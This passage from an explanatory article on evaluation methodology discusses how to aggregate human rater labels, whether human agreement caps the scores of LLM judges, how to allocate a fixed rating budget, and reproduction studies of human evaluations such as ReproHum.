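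The scoring rules may also have contributed. Jain and colleagues counted ties as "inaccurate" and "can't confidently assess" answers as wrong. Their reference labels also came from people, so the majority may sometimes have been right when the reference label was wrong.

### Ways to set the final label

Suppose three of five raters call the Merkel sentence faithful and two call it unfaithful. Researchers could handle this in four ways:

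| Method | Result | Effect on a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | "Faithful" | Removes scattered slips but keeps mistakes that most raters share |
| Adjudication | Whatever the expert or the discussion decides | Can overrule a mistaken majority, but may depend on one person's reading |
| Dropping the item | No label | Makes the benchmark easier |
| Keeping the distribution | 60% "faithful", 40% "unfaithful" | Preserves doubt, but complicates pass rates |

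Some researchers improve on a simple vote by estimating how reliable each rater is. A common method, the Dawid–Skene model, starts with provisional labels, estimates how often each rater makes each kind of mistake, and recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable raters. It repeats these steps until the labels stop changing. Chen and colleagues used the model to identify and remove several weak raters before labeling the remaining two-thirds of their data. The standard version assumes that raters make mistakes independently, so if the same sentences mislead most raters, the one rater who gets them right can look unreliable.

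Adjudication works best when the adjudicator has knowledge or time that the first raters lacked. For the contest's second dataset, the researchers returned unclear or disputed items to an expert in the subject. Adjudicators who see only disputed items never find the mistakes on which all the raters agreed, so it is worth including a random sample of unanimous items.

Dropping disputed items raises scores without improving any judge. If a judge is right on 90% of the clear sentences and 50% of the ambiguous ones, and 17% of the sentences are ambiguous, its overall accuracy is 83%, which rises to 90% if the ambiguous sentences are removed. Removing them may be fair if they have no single right answer. But raters also disagree when one of them spots a subtle error that the others missed, and a good judge should find those errors. Researchers should therefore confirm that a disputed item is ambiguous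 before dropping it.

Keeping the distribution avoids this choice. A judge can then give a probability for each label, and researchers can compare it with the share of raters who chose that label. For the Merkel sentence, a judge that gave "faithful" a probability of 60% would match the raters exactly. However, five raters are too few for a precise target. If 60% of a large group would choose "faithful", the share in a random group of five would have a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The distribution also includes careless errors, which researchers should correct before treating disagreement as information.

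The choice of final label can noticeably change a judge's score. In one test, Chen and colleagues replaced 15% of their final labels with dissenting raters' labels. An LLM judge's measured accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.7%, although its answers hadn't changed. Flipping 15% of the labels at random lowered accuracy further, to 66.4%, probably because random flips also affected easy items that the judge had answered correctly.

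### Is human agreement a ceiling for LLM judges?

Researchers often compare an LLM judge's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. They treat the agreement between people as a ceiling because they assume a judge can't be expected to match people better than people match one another.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*, tested constraints such as using a given tone and supporting every claim with a reason. Two experts judged 250 outputs, and their agreement was 0.94. The LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed less with the experts than they did with each other, at 0.82 with one and 0.83 with the other.

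The paper doesn't specify its measure of agreement, so it's unclear how serious that gap is. In the main results, the LLM judge passed an average of about 94% of the constraints it assessed. If the experts passed a similar share, a judge that always answered "followed" would match them about 94% of the time, so a raw agreement of 82% would be poor. A kappa of 0.82 would be very good.

The second case looks better for the judge. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a user tells a model to answer as, for example, a cardiologist. Three people and an LLM judge used the same checklists on 100 pairs of outputs, covering 2,443 checklist judgements. Kappa between people was 0.62. The judge's kappas with the three people were 0.69, 0.60 and 0.70, so it agreed with two of them more than people agreed with each other.

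This is possible because human agreement isn't a true ceiling. When two people disagree, at least one of them has usually made a mistake, and two people have two chances to make one. A perfect judge makes none, so it disagrees with a person only when that person is wrong. Suppose the two labels are equally common, and raters are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. If a rater's kappa with the correct labels is $k$, then:

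$$\kappa_{\text{two people}} = k^2 \qquad\qquad \kappa_{\text{person and perfect judge}} = k$$

With a kappa of 0.62 between people, a perfect judge would have a kappa of $\sqrt{0.62}$, or about 0.79, with each of them. The judge in this study scored below that, so it could still improve even if it is as good as a person.

When people disagree on labels, a model judge that agrees with them about as often as they agree with each other could probably replace one of them without making the labels less consistent. But it could also be repeating their mistakes. Good agreement also doesn't guarantee that a study's conclusion will hold with another judge. In a study by Ji and colleagues, the judge agreed well with people about whether outputs were correct in their subject area. Yet when three other models rescored 200 pairs, the judges differed on whether assigning a role made answers more or less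 correct. Agreement with people was low on tone and consistency of style, so the researchers used those results only for description.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, question whether people should set the standard. They had 20 graduate students compare pairs of answers to 50 questions, showing each pair in opposite orders to different students. The verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and for 33.2% when they all came from the same model. On the full set of 650 questions, the most consistent LLM judge gave conflicting verdicts for 7.2% and 25.0% of pairs, respectively.

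That comparison favors the LLM, because it checks one model's agreement with itself but one person's agreement with another person. A judge can also be consistently wrong. Still, the 33.2% is a good reason not to treat one person's preference between similar answers as the truth. These were overall preferences, and people might agree more about a specific constraint or claim.

Researchers who compare an automated judge with human annotators can learn more by reporting its accuracy separately for unanimous and disputed items. If the judge disagrees with a unanimous group, someone should check which is right. On disputed items, researchers should compare the judge's labels with adjudicated ones, because matching a 3–2 vote is weak evidence that the judge is correct.

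### More items or more raters?

With a fixed budget, researchers can have one person judge many outputs or several people judge fewer. To compare models, it is usually better to judge more outputs. Suppose model A is really faithful in 90% of its outputs and model B in 80%, and researchers can afford 600 ratings per model. If each rater is right 75% of the time, with independent mistakes in both directions, the options are:

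| Outputs per model | Raters per output | Accuracy of final labels | Measured pass rates | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 1 | 75% | 70% and 65% | 1.9 |
| 200 | 3 | 84% | 78% and 71% | 1.6 |
| 120 | 5 | 90% | 82% and 74% | 1.5 |

The last column measures how clearly the results separate the two models. It is highest with one rater per output, but that option also underestimates both pass rates and halves the gap between them. Estimating the actual failure rate requires more accurate labels, and so does building a benchmark for LLM judges, because each wrong label can penalize a correct judge.

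Researchers can also collect extra ratings only where raters disagree. In the first round of labeling TRIVIA+, two people judged each sentence. If they disagreed, two more people judged it, and if no label had three votes by then, another two did. If each rater is 75% accurate, as assumed above, there are two possible labels, and a coin toss settles any remaining ties, this method would take about 3.0 ratings per sentence on average and give 88% accuracy. Collecting three ratings for every sentence would give 84%. However, if the first two people make the same mistake, the process stops and the sentence keeps the wrong label.

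Researchers can't calculate agreement if only one person rates each output, so they should have several people judge a subset. They should spread the rest over many raters and have each person judge outputs from every model. Otherwise, one strict rater could make a model look worse than it is.

### What happens with new raters?

The most direct test of an evaluation is to repeat it with different people. The ReproHum campaign does this for published language research, and ReproNLP, a related series of shared tasks, collects such studies.

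Ito and colleagues repeated a 2022 evaluation of summaries of Chinese customer-service conversations as part of ReproHum. The original researchers had tested a new method on two summarization systems and concluded that it generally improved the summaries. Ito and colleagues used the same 100 conversations and recruited three new raters, all native speakers of Mandarin. All three raters judged 10 of the conversations, and each of the other 90 had one rater, as in the original study.

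Average kappa was 0.48 in both the original study and the rerun, and the two sets of average scores had a correlation of about 0.90. Even so, the rerun didn't support the original conclusion. The new method still helped one system slightly, but the other system's overall scores were the same or worse with it. Only one of the four statistically significant differences in the original study was significant again in the rerun.

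The high correlation doesn't show that the two groups of raters agree about which method is better. It covers 32 averages for different qualities, and fluency scores were much higher than informativeness scores in both studies, which raises the correlation even if the groups disagree about the methods. In the rerun, only 9 to 12 of the 16 comparisons between the old and new methods had the same result as before.

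The range is 9 to 12 because the original paper didn't explain how the researchers had combined the three scores for the shared conversations, so Ito and colleagues analyzed their data in four ways. They also criticized the original study for running many significance tests without correcting for multiple comparisons, and for drawing conclusions from differences that weren't significant.

This single study can't show how often evaluations fail to reproduce, and it covered informativeness, repetition and fluency rather than faithfulness. Many evaluations are hard to repeat at all. The title of a 2023 paper by Belz, Thomson and Reiter lists missing information, unresponsive authors and experimental flaws as obstacles.

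Ito and colleagues suggest two responses to the low agreement. If raters had understood the instructions differently, the original researchers could have revised the guidelines and started again. If the disagreements were legitimate, they could have had several people judge every summary. Using three raters for all 100 conversations would have taken 2.5 times as many ratings, but it would have shown whether the new method's small advantage depended on who judged each conversation.
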